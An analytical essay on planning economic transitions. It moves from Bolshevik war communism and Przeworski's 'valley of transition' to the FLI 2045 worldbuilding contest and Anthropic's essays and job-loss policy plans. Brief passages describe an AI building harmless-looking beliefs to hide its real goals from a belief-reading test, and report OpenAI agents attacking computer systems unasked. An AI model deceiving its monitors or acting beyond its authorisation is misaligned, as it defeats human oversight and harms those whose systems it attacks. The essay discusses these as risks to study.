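In the spring of 1918 Lenin wanted to keep many capitalist managers in their jobs and learn from them. By the end of June a civil war had begun, and the government had nationalised large-scale industry and was sending armed detachments into the villages for grain. From January 1919 it gave each province a quota of grain to deliver. It banned most private trade and printed so much money that the rouble became almost worthless, and workers came to receive most of their pay as rations. Lenin later called this system war communism.

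According to Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR*, Russian industry produced 31% as much in 1921 as in 1913, and large-scale industry only 21%. Coal production fell from 29 million tonnes to 9 million, and farm output to 60% of its earlier level. Roughly two thirds of Petrograd's inhabitants died or left between 1917 and 1920, and many of those who left went to the countryside to look for food. After a drought in 1921, a famine killed several million people.

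War would have done terrible damage under any government. The economy was already failing in 1917 after three years of fighting Germany. Enemy armies then cut the Bolsheviks off from Ukrainian grain, Donets coal and Baku oil for long periods, while foreign powers blockaded their ports. Taking grain by quota was not a specifically Marxist idea either, since the tsar's government had ordered compulsory deliveries in late 1916. A state that has to feed soldiers and has no manufactured goods to offer peasants in return has few good ways to get grain.

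The last large White army left Crimea in November 1920, but that same month the government extended nationalisation to small workshops. In December it gave local committees the power to tell peasants what to sow, and it kept requisitioning crops through the winter. Peasants who expected to lose whatever they grew beyond their own needs still had good reason to plant less after the fighting ended. Some Bolsheviks had come to see worthless money and rationing as the arrival of communism. In a 1920 book on the economics of the transition, Nikolai Bukharin, one of the party's main theorists, treated the fall in output as an unavoidable consequence of revolution.

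The retreat followed revolts by peasants in Tambov province and, in March 1921, by sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had once been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters. That month the party congress replaced requisitioning with a tax in kind. The government set the tax at 240 million poods of grain (a pood is about 16 kilograms), compared with a requisition target of 423 million, and peasants could sell whatever was left. Under what became known as the New Economic Policy, private traders and small manufacturers returned, while the state kept the banks, heavy industry and foreign trade. Production recovered over the next five years or so, but peace and the new policy arrived so close together that nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

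Lenin himself gave both explanations in 1921. In April he said that war and ruin had forced war communism on the party. In October he admitted that the Bolsheviks had presumed, without thinking it through, that a state could organise production and distribution on communist lines in a country of small peasants.

The admission suggests what a plan might have changed. Most Russians were peasants working their own plots, and Marx's certificate scheme made no provision for them. Engels had written in 1894 that socialists should win small farmers over by example and never expropriate them by force. That was a sound principle, but it didn't explain how a government could get bread to the cities when its factories had nothing to sell. Someone who had worked on that problem in advance might have proposed a fixed tax and a legal market in 1919 or 1920, but could not have supplied the missing coal.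 It therefore seems fair to blame the war for most of the initial collapse, and the lack of a transition policy for some of its depth and for the last terrible winter.

In a later chapter, *Marx, Engels, and Some (Non-Foundational) Arguments against Utopian Socialism*, Leopold makes a broader charge, though he says he will not defend it there. He finds it plausible that some of the twentieth century's disasters reflect the Marxist refusal to think about institutions. He also likes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reply to Marx that unless people write recipes for future kitchens, "there's no reason to think we'll get food we like". Cohen's point needs amending in Russia's case, because even a beautiful description of the higher phase of communism would have been little use in Petrograd in 1920, when people urgently needed a plan for getting through the next harvest.

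The Bolsheviks made no political retreat during the transition. They won about a quarter of the vote for the Constituent Assembly in November 1917 and dissolved the assembly after it had met for one day. The congress that reopened the markets in 1921 also banned factions inside the party. Kautsky (1919), in *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat*, compared the new regime unfavourably with the Paris Commune, in which every socialist group had taken part.

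### The valley of transition

A change that would eventually leave people better off can still lose elections before the benefits arrive. The political scientist Adam Przeworski made this argument about socialism in *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985). Even if workers would be richer under socialism, owners would stop investing in their firms as soon as they expected to lose them, so incomes would drop before the new system could deliver any gains. Workers who care about their standard of living may then rationally vote to turn back. Przeworski called this period of losses the valley of transition.

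A simple example shows how long the loss from reform can last. Suppose that without reform, average income starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year. With reform, it falls at once to 70 and then rises by 6 a year. The gap starts at 30 and closes by 4 a year, so the paths cross after 7.5 years. By then people have lost a total of 112.5, more than a year's income at the starting level. Making up that loss takes another 7.5 years of higher income.

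| Year | Income without reform | Income with reform | Total gained or lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 108 | 94 | −88 |
| 7.5 | 115 | 115 | −112.5 |
| 8 | 116 | 118 | −112 |
| 12 | 124 | 142 | −72 |
| 15 | 130 | 160 | 0 |

If the country votes every four years, it holds three elections before voters recover their losses. At the first, people are poorer than on the day the reform began. At the second, the government can truthfully say that the reform has overtaken the old path by 2, but voters are still down 112 overall.

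Doubt makes the valley much longer. Suppose voters see an even chance of the faster growth, and think that otherwise income will rise from 70 by the old 2 a year. Expected growth is then 4 a year, so the paths cross after 15 years and voters recover their losses after 30. A reform that is worth having if it works can therefore be a bad bet for anyone over fifty.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright used the same curve in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), where he called the dip a transition trough. He asked whether socialists could break sharply with capitalism and remain democratic. He thought that if the trough is deep and long, the middle classes will desert the coalition and an elected government will fall. A government could survive the trough by refusing to hold elections, but he doubted that such a regime would then build the democratic socialism that justified the transition, a worry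 that fits Russia's history well.

Voters are not always so quick to turn back. Poland's economy shrank by nearly a fifth in 1990 and 1991, when a government that grew out of the Solidarity movement rapidly introduced markets. In 1993 voters replaced its successors with a coalition led by former communists, who kept most of the reforms. The reforms survived partly because the old system had few defenders left and people could see in Western Europe what the changes might lead to.

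Reformers can also make the valley shallower and shorter. If compensation halves the initial fall, so that the low point is 85, and paying for it cuts the yearly rise from 6 to 5, the paths cross after five years and people recover their losses after ten. Reformers then have to survive two elections instead of three. Kautsky's bonds would have worked partly like this, although they would have compensated the owners, who stop investing because they fear losing everything.

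Karl Popper later recommended gradual reform, which he called piecemeal engineering. If the same reform is split into three equal instalments, five years apart, income never falls more than about 13 below the old path, instead of 30. But it takes 12.5 years for income to rise above the old path for good, and nearly 19 to make up the losses. Voters can stop after the first instalment if it disappoints them, which makes gradual reform easier to agree to. The same option gives opponents two more chances to end a reform that is working.

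AI might raise total income from its first year, so that a chart of the whole economy shows no dip, while a translator or a junior accountant permanently loses half of their pay. The money to compensate them would then exist from the start, unlike in Russia in 1918. Somebody would still have to tax the people who were gaining before the people who were losing gave up on the change.

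## A contest that required a timeline for every year to 2045

Bellamy covered the public takeover of American industry in one paragraph, and Marx thought that planning such things in advance was a distraction. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022 that offered prizes for describing a hopeful world in 2045 in which AGI already existed, with a year-by-year history of how that world came about. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* reports that 144 teams took part, with 352 members from 44 countries. The Millennium Project's *2045 World Build Contest* (2022) reports that five of the participants came from a futures research organisation.

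### What entrants had to submit

The contest's winner would receive $20,000, and the two entries in second place would get $10,000 each. Five more entries would earn $2,000 each for coming third, and another ten would earn $1,000 each for coming fourth. These prizes added up to $60,000, and the judges could award up to $10,000 more at their discretion. Prizes increased with team size, so a team of five would get double, and the organisers advertised a total of up to $100,000. Entries closed on 15 April 2022. The judges picked 20 finalists, gave the public a month to comment, and considered the comments when ranking the finalists.

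For each year from 2022 to 2045, entrants had to give at least two events, such as an invention or a treaty, and one data point, such as a rise in GDP. A full timeline therefore had at least 48 events and 24 data points. Judges marked an entry down if it covered fewer than 23 of the 24 years but disqualified it only if it covered fewer than ten, so a team could stay in the contest with 14 years blank.

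Entrants also submitted two stories of up to 1,000 words, each about one person's day in 2045, and a picture, video or piece of music. They answered 13 questions about their world, mostly in under 250 words each. The draft questions that the Future of Life Institute published in January covered how the world had kept AGI safe and avoided arms races, and whether wealth had become more equal, but not what happened to people who lost their jobs.

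In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, explained why the contest starts with 2045. He thought that people who start from the present tend to imagine only small changes, and that jumping ahead frees them to imagine larger ones. Entrants could then work out what would have to happen in between, much as planners do in backcasting. He had some evidence that the exercise produces ideas from a similar event in 2019, where participants invented AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a lawyer has towards a client. That idea led to two published papers.

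### A peaceful path by rule

The organisers fixed much of the story in advance. AGI had to arrive by 2040, at least five years before the timeline ended. In every entry, AI was to be transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China were to have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power, while India, Africa and South America were rising. The world was to have avoided major wars and other global catastrophes, and its future had to look bright.

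Entrants therefore had to write a timeline for a future in which the organisers had already ruled out the most likely disasters. When the Future of Life Institute announced the contest on the EA Forum, several readers objected that AGI would almost certainly upset the balance of power. The institute explained in a note added on 21 January that it wanted entrants to concentrate on how the world might avoid such upsets, as well as wars and catastrophes. Aguirre admitted in the interview that there was "a little bit of tension" between such a powerful technology and a world that had changed so little, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job.

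This defence is reasonable up to a point, since people can learn a lot by asking why a war didn't happen. But entrants knew that their world would stay peaceful whether or not they explained it well, and the timeline rule didn't require them to show a moment when peace nearly failed. Russia invaded Ukraine fifteen days after the interview appeared on 9 February 2022, while the contest was still open.

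Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different problem. Whether AI turns out well depends partly on things nobody can change, such as the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match people's. Entrants who had to produce a happy ending would set all of these to "easy mode". He compared it to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would write about a less infectious virus and better vaccines, and a government that planned from their stories might order lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too weak to stop the disease. Kokotajlo's team later wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe as a proposal and not a prediction.

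Kokotajlo wanted entrants to start from a realistic world and then describe actions that would improve it, however difficult. An organiser agreed that success through people's choices was more interesting than success through luck. The organiser said they would consider adjusting the rules, but the ground rules stayed the same.

Some writers found ways around the contest's rules. In "Hall of Mirrors", a third-place entry that the Future of Life Institute later featured in a podcast series, people keep AGI out of practical use while narrower AI systems transform the world. The entry satisfies the rule about AGI by making AGI almost irrelevant. A commenter on the contest announcement pointed out that a story could also meet the rules if life improved steadily until 2045 while an uncontrolled AI prepared to wipe out humanity by 2050. The commenter thought this quite likely in reality but expected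 judges to mark it down.

### David Wood's forty-eight entries

David Wood, a futurist who blogs as dw2, followed the timeline rule exactly in *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), which has two short entries and a figure for each of the 24 years.

Nobody in particular invents AGI in this history. In 2034 an alliance of democracies that has grown from 16 members to 90 agrees to enforce safety rules called the Singularity Principles. In 2036 the last major sceptic, a philosophy professor, accepts that AGI exists, and the pope gives his blessing. By 2038 the AGI has improved itself far beyond human comprehension, and 0.1% of people say they oppose it. A year later it is running survival training that everyone over ten attends 72 days a year, though Wood doesn't say who gave it the authority.

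Job loss appears only in the data points. The share of working-age Americans who neither work nor look for work is 38% in 2024, 58% in 2033 and 96% in 2040. More than a hundred million Americans must stop working in those sixteen years, most of them in the last seven, but Wood's 48 entries include no layoffs, strikes or elections fought over the subject. Only the 2024 entry suggests how these people live. In it, South Korea begins a trial of universal basic income that other countries later build on, though Wood never says who pays for it.

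He says more about other crises. In 2023, AI-generated fake news sets off riots that kill more than 10,000 people, and interest in the Singularity Principles grows. In 2024, terrorists release an engineered virus and Iran and Israel fight a cyberwar, so governments promise to prevent a repetition. North and South Korea exchange missiles in 2027, which leads to a new regime in the North and better relations between the two countries. After a destructive cyber battle over Taiwan in 2028, the world's nations commit more seriously to avoiding another.

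These causal links make the timeline more than a list, but they always have the same effect. Everybody learns the right lesson from every disaster, and nobody uses one to seize power or close a border. The disasters stop after 2028, eight years before AGI, and the worst disturbance after that is protesters chanting at a woman's 125th birthday party. Annual violent deaths fall ten-thousandfold, from 590,000 in 2022 to 59 in 2045.

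In another part of his entry, *Timeline to 2045: questions answered* (dw2, 2022), Wood credits the safety of AGI to a global project that he describes as among the most momentous and challenging in human history. The timeline's closest equivalent is a single line about the 2034 agreement, which gives no sign that the work was difficult.

Two years later, outside the contest, he wrote *Dateline 1st January 2036* (dw2, 2024), a scenario in which people behave quite differently. Humanity gets one warning after another and prefers distractions each time. His first example is the real WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which spread to as many as 300,000 computers in 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. He could evidently have a crisis lead to reform or to nothing, and the contest rules in 2022 required a bright future.

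### Three winners with a mechanism

Mako Yass of Auckland wrote the winning entry, "To Light", alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) describes the future he imagines, in which an AI-designed pill cures most diseases, every person owns an equal share of all resources, and some people live in vast structures around the sun. The entry's route to that future is unusual. Yass thinks AGI will come abruptly, perhaps a few years after self-driving cars, and that the first attempt to control it may be the only one.

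In his story, researchers learn to read an AI system's beliefs directly, so that it answers questions without knowing it has been asked. The host of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview gave the example of a team reporting that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. The fear this causes persuades governments and companies to form a global alliance, which builds a safe AGI. Virtual reality helps, because once people everywhere can work as if they were in one room, rival organisations find it hard to keep secrets and race.

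In Yass's timeline, one event does cause the next, and people have clear reasons for acting when they do. He gives less attention to who would lose. Resetting the distribution of wealth from scratch would take nearly everything from the people who own the most, but the conflict he dramatises is over a small number of people who refuse the pill. Wage earners hardly appear, since the reset would make their wages much less important. When asked how the equal shares would work, Yass said that nobody knows yet and that people need to figure it out very soon.

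A world called "Core Central", by seven researchers at two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), shared second place. In CSER's summary, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), AGI arrives in 2040, the last year the rules allowed, as a network of AI systems with its headquarters under the Antarctic ice. Governments have greatly increased funding for alignment since the late 2020s, and a new UN agency checks that the network respects different cultures. People are "becoming free from the necessities of labour", and many take up study or hobbies. The summary leaves out what they live on while this happens.

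In the team's scenario, the network spreads through a snowball effect. John Burden, a member of the team, told the Future of Life Institute that some countries let the network help them govern and did well, so others joined. There is some trouble, including standoffs involving autonomous weapons, but by the end of the timeline the countries are about to vote on merging into a single state. Burden said the likely losers would be dictators, countries used to being powerful, and technology companies that would want to build an AGI of their own. He thought the companies' resistance would have to be handled "with proper outreach". That would be very hard, because it means persuading the richest firms in the world to give up their most valuable product.

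His colleague Henry Shevlin said that with seven authors there was no single clean story, and that this made the world feel more realistic. Perhaps it did, since many things also happen side by side in real history. But when a timeline is messy because its authors had different interests, a reader cannot tell which events the good outcome depends on, so the timeline is still hard to use as a guide.

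"Peace Through Prophecy", another second-place entry, had the most explicit chain of events. Jackson Wagner, who led the team, summarises it in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. Governments adopt new forms of voting and prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of policies, and so make wiser decisions. Rival countries copy them because they want to grow as fast. The better-run governments then recognise the danger from misaligned AI and agree on a plan to deal with it.

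Competition is a believable reason for the second step, but the first is harder to believe because politicians who do well under the present system would have to adopt a new one before any rival had shown that it worked. In a comment on the contest's announcement, Wagner admitted that his story made the reforms sound effortless and inevitable, when they were actually "a bit of a longshot" and would take a lot of hard work by many people. He hoped the story would inspire some of that work.

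### What the first-prize author left out

In a comment under Wagner's guide to the finalists, Yass mentioned that he had written an appendix examining his own proposals "in brighter and harsher light". The appendix is probably the most useful document to come out of the contest, because it records what an entrant knew but chose to leave out.

Yass's largest doubt is about the test that everything else depends on. An AI system that expected people to read its beliefs might build a harmless-looking set of beliefs for them to find and hide its real goals elsewhere. Yass had thought of this problem before the deadline but set it aside to finish the entry. He still had no solution when he wrote the appendix, but he argued that the test would be worth having even if it caught only some dangerous systems.

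The politics also had gaps. The plan depends on world leaders reacting sensibly when researchers show them the frightening result. If they don't, Yass wrote, "come back and talk to me again". The entry's alliance delegates need only a week of relaxed discussion to agree on a way of combining the wishes of all humanity. Yass found that line so implausible that he laughed whenever he reread it, but he kept it because he was afraid that predicting endless conflict might help cause it.

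Two of the prizewinners knew that their paths were too smooth, and both had kept them smooth partly for the effect on readers. The timeline rule couldn't prevent this, because it required only that something happen in every year, and an easy agreement meets that requirement as well as a failed one.

### The first five years, checked

The organisers said that worldbuilding is not prediction, so by their standards a wrong date doesn't count as a failure. But they also hoped the submissions would serve as roadmaps and suggest real policies, and almost five years of the timeline have now passed. Here are Wood's ten timeline entries for that period, submitted on 11 April 2022.

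| Year | Wood's entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US midterm elections produce deadlock and a desire for constructive politics | Republicans narrowly won the House and Democrats kept the Senate |
| 2022 | A major stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to hold a fixed value) collapses, with wide effects | TerraUSD collapsed in May |
| 2023 | AI-driven fake news provokes riots that kill over 10,000 | No riots on this scale |
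| 2023 | The G7 becomes a group of 16 democracies | The G7 kept its seven members |
| 2024 | South Korea starts a nationwide trial of basic income | No nationwide trial began |
| 2024 | A terrorist virus and an Iran–Israel cyberwar lead to international commitments | No such virus; Iran and Israel exchanged missile fire, and fought a twelve-day war in 2025 |
| 2025 | Storms and floods kill tens of thousands in both North America and Europe; a rushed geo-engineering trial follows | Neither happened |
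| 2025 | The US gets a Secretary for the Future, and more states adopt ranked-choice voting | No such post; voters in four states had rejected ranked-choice voting in November 2024 |
| 2026 | A song made entirely by AI tops the hit parade | An AI-generated country song topped a Billboard digital sales chart in November 2025 |
| 2026 | Russia's president falls, and democracy spreads among its neighbours | Vladimir Putin had begun a fifth term in 2024 |

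Three of the ten predicted events came roughly true, and two of those were only months away when Wood wrote. The predicted lessons were much less accurate. After the deadlock of 2022, the House of Representatives removed its own speaker. The collapse of TerraUSD did help produce a law, but the United States took three years to pass it, and it covers stablecoins rather than the dangers of flawed financial systems in general.

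Wood's least accurate predictions were about AI itself. His timeline has no entry for anything like ChatGPT, which appeared seven months after he submitted it. His one AI milestone for 2026 is the hit song, and he puts an AI's first profound contribution to mathematics in 2031, but, as VentureBeat reported, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The alliance of democracies, which in his timeline forms in 2023 and agrees to enforce safety rules for AI in 2034, does not exist yet. Wood gave governments about a decade to organise before AI became dangerous, but they have had much less time and made much less progress.

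That comparison is possible only because the contest required Wood to write down dates, which few people who write positive visions do. The rule also exposed the jump in Americans without work, where a vaguer writer could have said that people gradually found other things to do. But the dates help little once events depart from them. If AGI comes ten years early, the democracies might unite faster or not at all, and Wood gives no reason for their uniting that would let a reader tell which.

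Yass's story is easier to move to another year, because it needs only a frightening result and people who respond to it. Jones's *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* announced the contest's winners. The same newsletter's issue of 1 August 2026, titled "The most urgent warning shot yet", reported a loss of control at OpenAI and a request from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for an option to slow down. In "To Light", a similar scare comes before anyone releases the system, and every advanced AI laboratory has to join a worldwide alliance in response.

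## Dario Amodei's two essays: the good outcome, then the dangerous years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. It describes how much life could improve within ten years of powerful AI arriving if everything goes right. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which followed in January 2026, describes the dangers people would have to survive first. That January he thought it hopeless to try to slow AI down substantially, but by September he was asking the industry to do it.

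### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He describes the five to ten years after such a system first exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He sets the risks aside because Anthropic usually writes about those, and because he thinks people also need something to hope for.

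Amodei doesn't expect millions of geniuses to transform everything at once. Cells take time to grow, however intelligent the researcher is. Particle physicists are short of data, and better theories can't replace it. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow the use of new inventions. Nobody can get around the laws of physics, but he thinks AI will over time find ways past many of the other obstacles, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments.

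Amodei's best-known estimate takes these limits into account. He reckons biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times faster, because a small number of researchers make most of them, often years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone realised it could be used for general gene editing. A tenfold speed-up would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Within those 5 to 10 years, he expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and he thinks cancer deaths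 could fall by 95%.

Readers can challenge each step of this argument, which they can't do with most positive visions. But it covers the middle years, when AI systems would be curing cancer and accountants would be learning that their employers no longer need them. Amodei estimates how fast medicine could advance, but not how fast a legislature could act. He comes closest in a footnote, where he guesses that the pace he describes is near the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence".

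### A route for democracies, but not for wages

Amodei does describe a transition path for international politics, which he calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, builds quickly, and keeps chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It uses its lead to become militarily superior. It also offers the benefits of AI to any country that supports it, so more countries join. Eventually the remaining autocracies are isolated and do better by giving up the contest and taking the same deal.

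The actors on this path have clear reasons to act, and the losers are offered something, but they might do harm before the offer becomes attractive. A government that expects to face a much stronger coalition in five years has good reason to act in year two, perhaps by stealing the models or attacking Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. This is the "last scramble" that worries Norman. Amodei admits that his strategy will be very difficult and needs extraordinarily wise decisions, but he doesn't discuss an adversary that acts early.

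He says much less about how people will make a living, citing "a lack of clear answers". He thinks people will do well at first, because if AI does 90% of a job, a worker can concentrate on the other 10% and get ten times as much done. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that this no longer holds, and the present economic system will stop making sense.

Society will then need to discuss how to organise the economy. Amodei suggests a large universal basic income, or an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people according to some judgement based on human values, but says that all such ideas have many possible problems. He takes comfort that civilisation has already moved from hunting to farming, then to feudalism and to industry. But those changes took generations, and many people who lived through them were worse off for much of their lives.

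### Why AI may not be like the tractor

*The Adolescence of Technology* is about what Amodei calls a "rite of passage". He asks readers to imagine advising a government on national security when a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027. The geniuses stand for AI systems, and he sees five dangers in them. They might have hostile goals of their own. Terrorists might use them to cause mass destruction, and a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if the AI systems are peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth. Finally, the new technology might disrupt society in unforeseen ways.

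The economic section builds on a forecast Amodei gave in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. He repeats the part about jobs in the essay. He thinks powerful AI may be only one or two years away, but he allows more time for the job losses because many companies will take years to adopt it.

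Amodei explains why similar warnings in the past were usually wrong. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Later, machines did most of the work, but farmers could cultivate much more land. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and people found work in factories and then offices. He would bet "pretty strongly" against this pattern repeating, for four reasons.

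AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did. Within two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all the code for some of Anthropic's engineers. Amodei concedes that speed alone would only make the adjustment more painful, since workers might still find new jobs eventually.

His second and more serious reason is breadth. A graduate who cannot find work in finance might normally try consulting or law, which require similar abilities, but AI may disrupt all three at once. AI may also be good at whatever new jobs appear, whereas threshing machines could not do the factory jobs that farm workers moved into.

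Third, AI tends to advance from lower to higher levels of ability, for example from a mediocre programmer to a very strong one. It may therefore displace less able people in every profession, and they cannot solve that by retraining. Amodei fears that they could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass.

Last, machines have usually left gaps for people to fill, such as loading the raw material. But AI companies look for the gaps in each new model and train the next one to close them, often within months.

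Amodei also argues that comparative advantage may not protect human workers. In economic theory, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. But he points out that if an AI system is thousands of times more productive than humans, even tiny transaction costs could make it not worth trading with them. And if the trade does happen, the wage may be too low to live on.

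### Five remedies that buy time

Amodei wants companies and governments to collect better and faster data on job losses. He wants AI companies to steer customers towards doing more with the same staff rather than cutting jobs. He thinks employers should move people to new roles and perhaps, once the companies are rich enough, keep paying employees whose work no longer has economic value. He also thinks wealthy people should give away much more, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He wants governments to tax those who gain most, because private giving can't solve a problem this large. He tells billionaires who dislike the idea that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

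Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The economic remedies name people who could act next year. But Amodei regards all five as ways to buy time, because he thinks AI will eventually be able to do everything. He hopes that by then people can use AI to help them "restructure markets in ways that work for everyone".

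That sentence is all he says about the settlement his remedies are meant to allow time for. It is hard to see who would commission the redesign or choose its aims. AI might well propose a better tax system than any economist has, but a legislature would still have to pass it over the objections of the people who would pay. In 2024 Amodei doubted that AI could plan an economy and said that governments should not hand economic policy over to it. He now relies on AI for the question he found hardest, though he hasn't contradicted himself, because advising on markets is a smaller role than central planning.

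The order of events makes this worse. Later in the essay, Amodei argues that democracy depends on ordinary people being needed to run the economy. If they lose that leverage, a few very rich people may come to control policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, and Elon Musk's had already passed that share before AI had most of its effect. Voters might therefore have the least power to demand a new settlement just when AI becomes good enough to design one. So governments should commit early to sharing the gains, while workers can still strike and their taxes still matter. Amodei supports redistribution but sets no deadline for it.

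### The forecast after fourteen months

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which was 4.2% in June. As Lichtenberg reports, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. No occupation in the Labor Department's classification had all of its tasks handled by Claude. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

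This is evidence against the early end of Amodei's range, but it doesn't refute his prediction, because his five years run until May 2030. It suggests that the remaining gaps in AI's abilities still protect many jobs. McCrory also found weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations, who are the group Amodei was talking about. A firm that stops recruiting graduates can shrink for years without dismissing anyone.

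The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a more general objection in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different. Amodei agrees that adoption takes time but expects it to be faster, because start-ups can replace companies that are slow to change. If Narayanan is right, the middle years could last decades, and governments could correct their mistakes as they went.

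Amodei's emphasis has moved back and forth. In May 2026 he again stressed, as he had in 2024, that people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. But in June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

### A plan with unemployment triggers

Anthropic published its most detailed account of the economic transition alongside the June essay. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* that the company also announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes different measures for each of three levels of American unemployment.

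| Unemployment | Main proposals | What Anthropic leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans; temporary top-up pay for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs; tax credits for firms that keep staff and move them into new roles | How much to put in the accounts |
| About 10% | Automatic extension of unemployment benefits; monthly payments when benefits run out; rules that slow displacement at every firm | What the rules would require of firms |
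| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possibly basic income, a public fund that owns AI shares, and new taxes | Which of these to adopt |

This is much closer to a transition path than anything in the two essays, because each level of unemployment gives a government a reason to act. Anthropic also warns that some of the plan's measures, such as tax credits for keeping staff, help in a temporary slump but could do harm if demand for human work never recovers, because they tie incomes more tightly to jobs. The investment accounts grow slowly, so governments have to start them before much disruption is visible.

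The plan is vague in the same places as the essays. For the highest level of unemployment, Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", and it expects society to need help from more capable AI systems. The threshold is also unclear, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether it means the American unemployment peak of 14.8% in April 2020 or the peak of about 25% in 1933.

In September Anthropic released a model of three economic futures up to 2030. In the extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge work without help, and this future would probably require AI that improves itself, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in this scenario the economy is 32% larger by 2030, unemployment is nearly 12%, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

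For every $100 the economy produced before, workers received $60. In the extreme scenario it produces $132, and workers receive 45% of that, or $59.40. Workers as a group become slightly poorer even though the economy has grown by about a third, while the income of investors and owners rises from $40 to about $73. A government would have plenty to redistribute, which is why Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that policymakers "should get ready to spend" (NPR, *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026). But Anthropic notes that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so unless Congress changes the tax system first, the government would collect a shrinking share of the money it needs to spend.

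McCrory stresses that the scenarios are not predictions. Even the extreme one only just passes the middle level of Anthropic's plan by 2030. Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment covers the same years and extends well above that level.

### From "untenable" to slowing down

In January Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would carry on, and that autocracies would carry on even if all the democracies stopped. He thought AI could be slowed only slightly. Export controls on chips could hold China back for a few years, and democracies could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. He ended by saying that humanity tends to find the strength it needs at the last minute. The critique *On the Adolescence of Technology* compared this strategy to the way Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer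 survive.

Eight months later he had changed his mind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

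He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law hinders this. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

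Amodei explained that he had opposed earlier calls for a pause because nobody could say how they would use the extra time. Now researchers could use an extra year or two to study models that actually deceive and cheat. Asking how the time would be used is a good test, and his economic remedies only partly pass it. Since June, Anthropic has had research to fund and a list of policies to evaluate, but still no economic settlement that it wants the extra time to produce. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, so a year or two might not be enough even to change the tax system.

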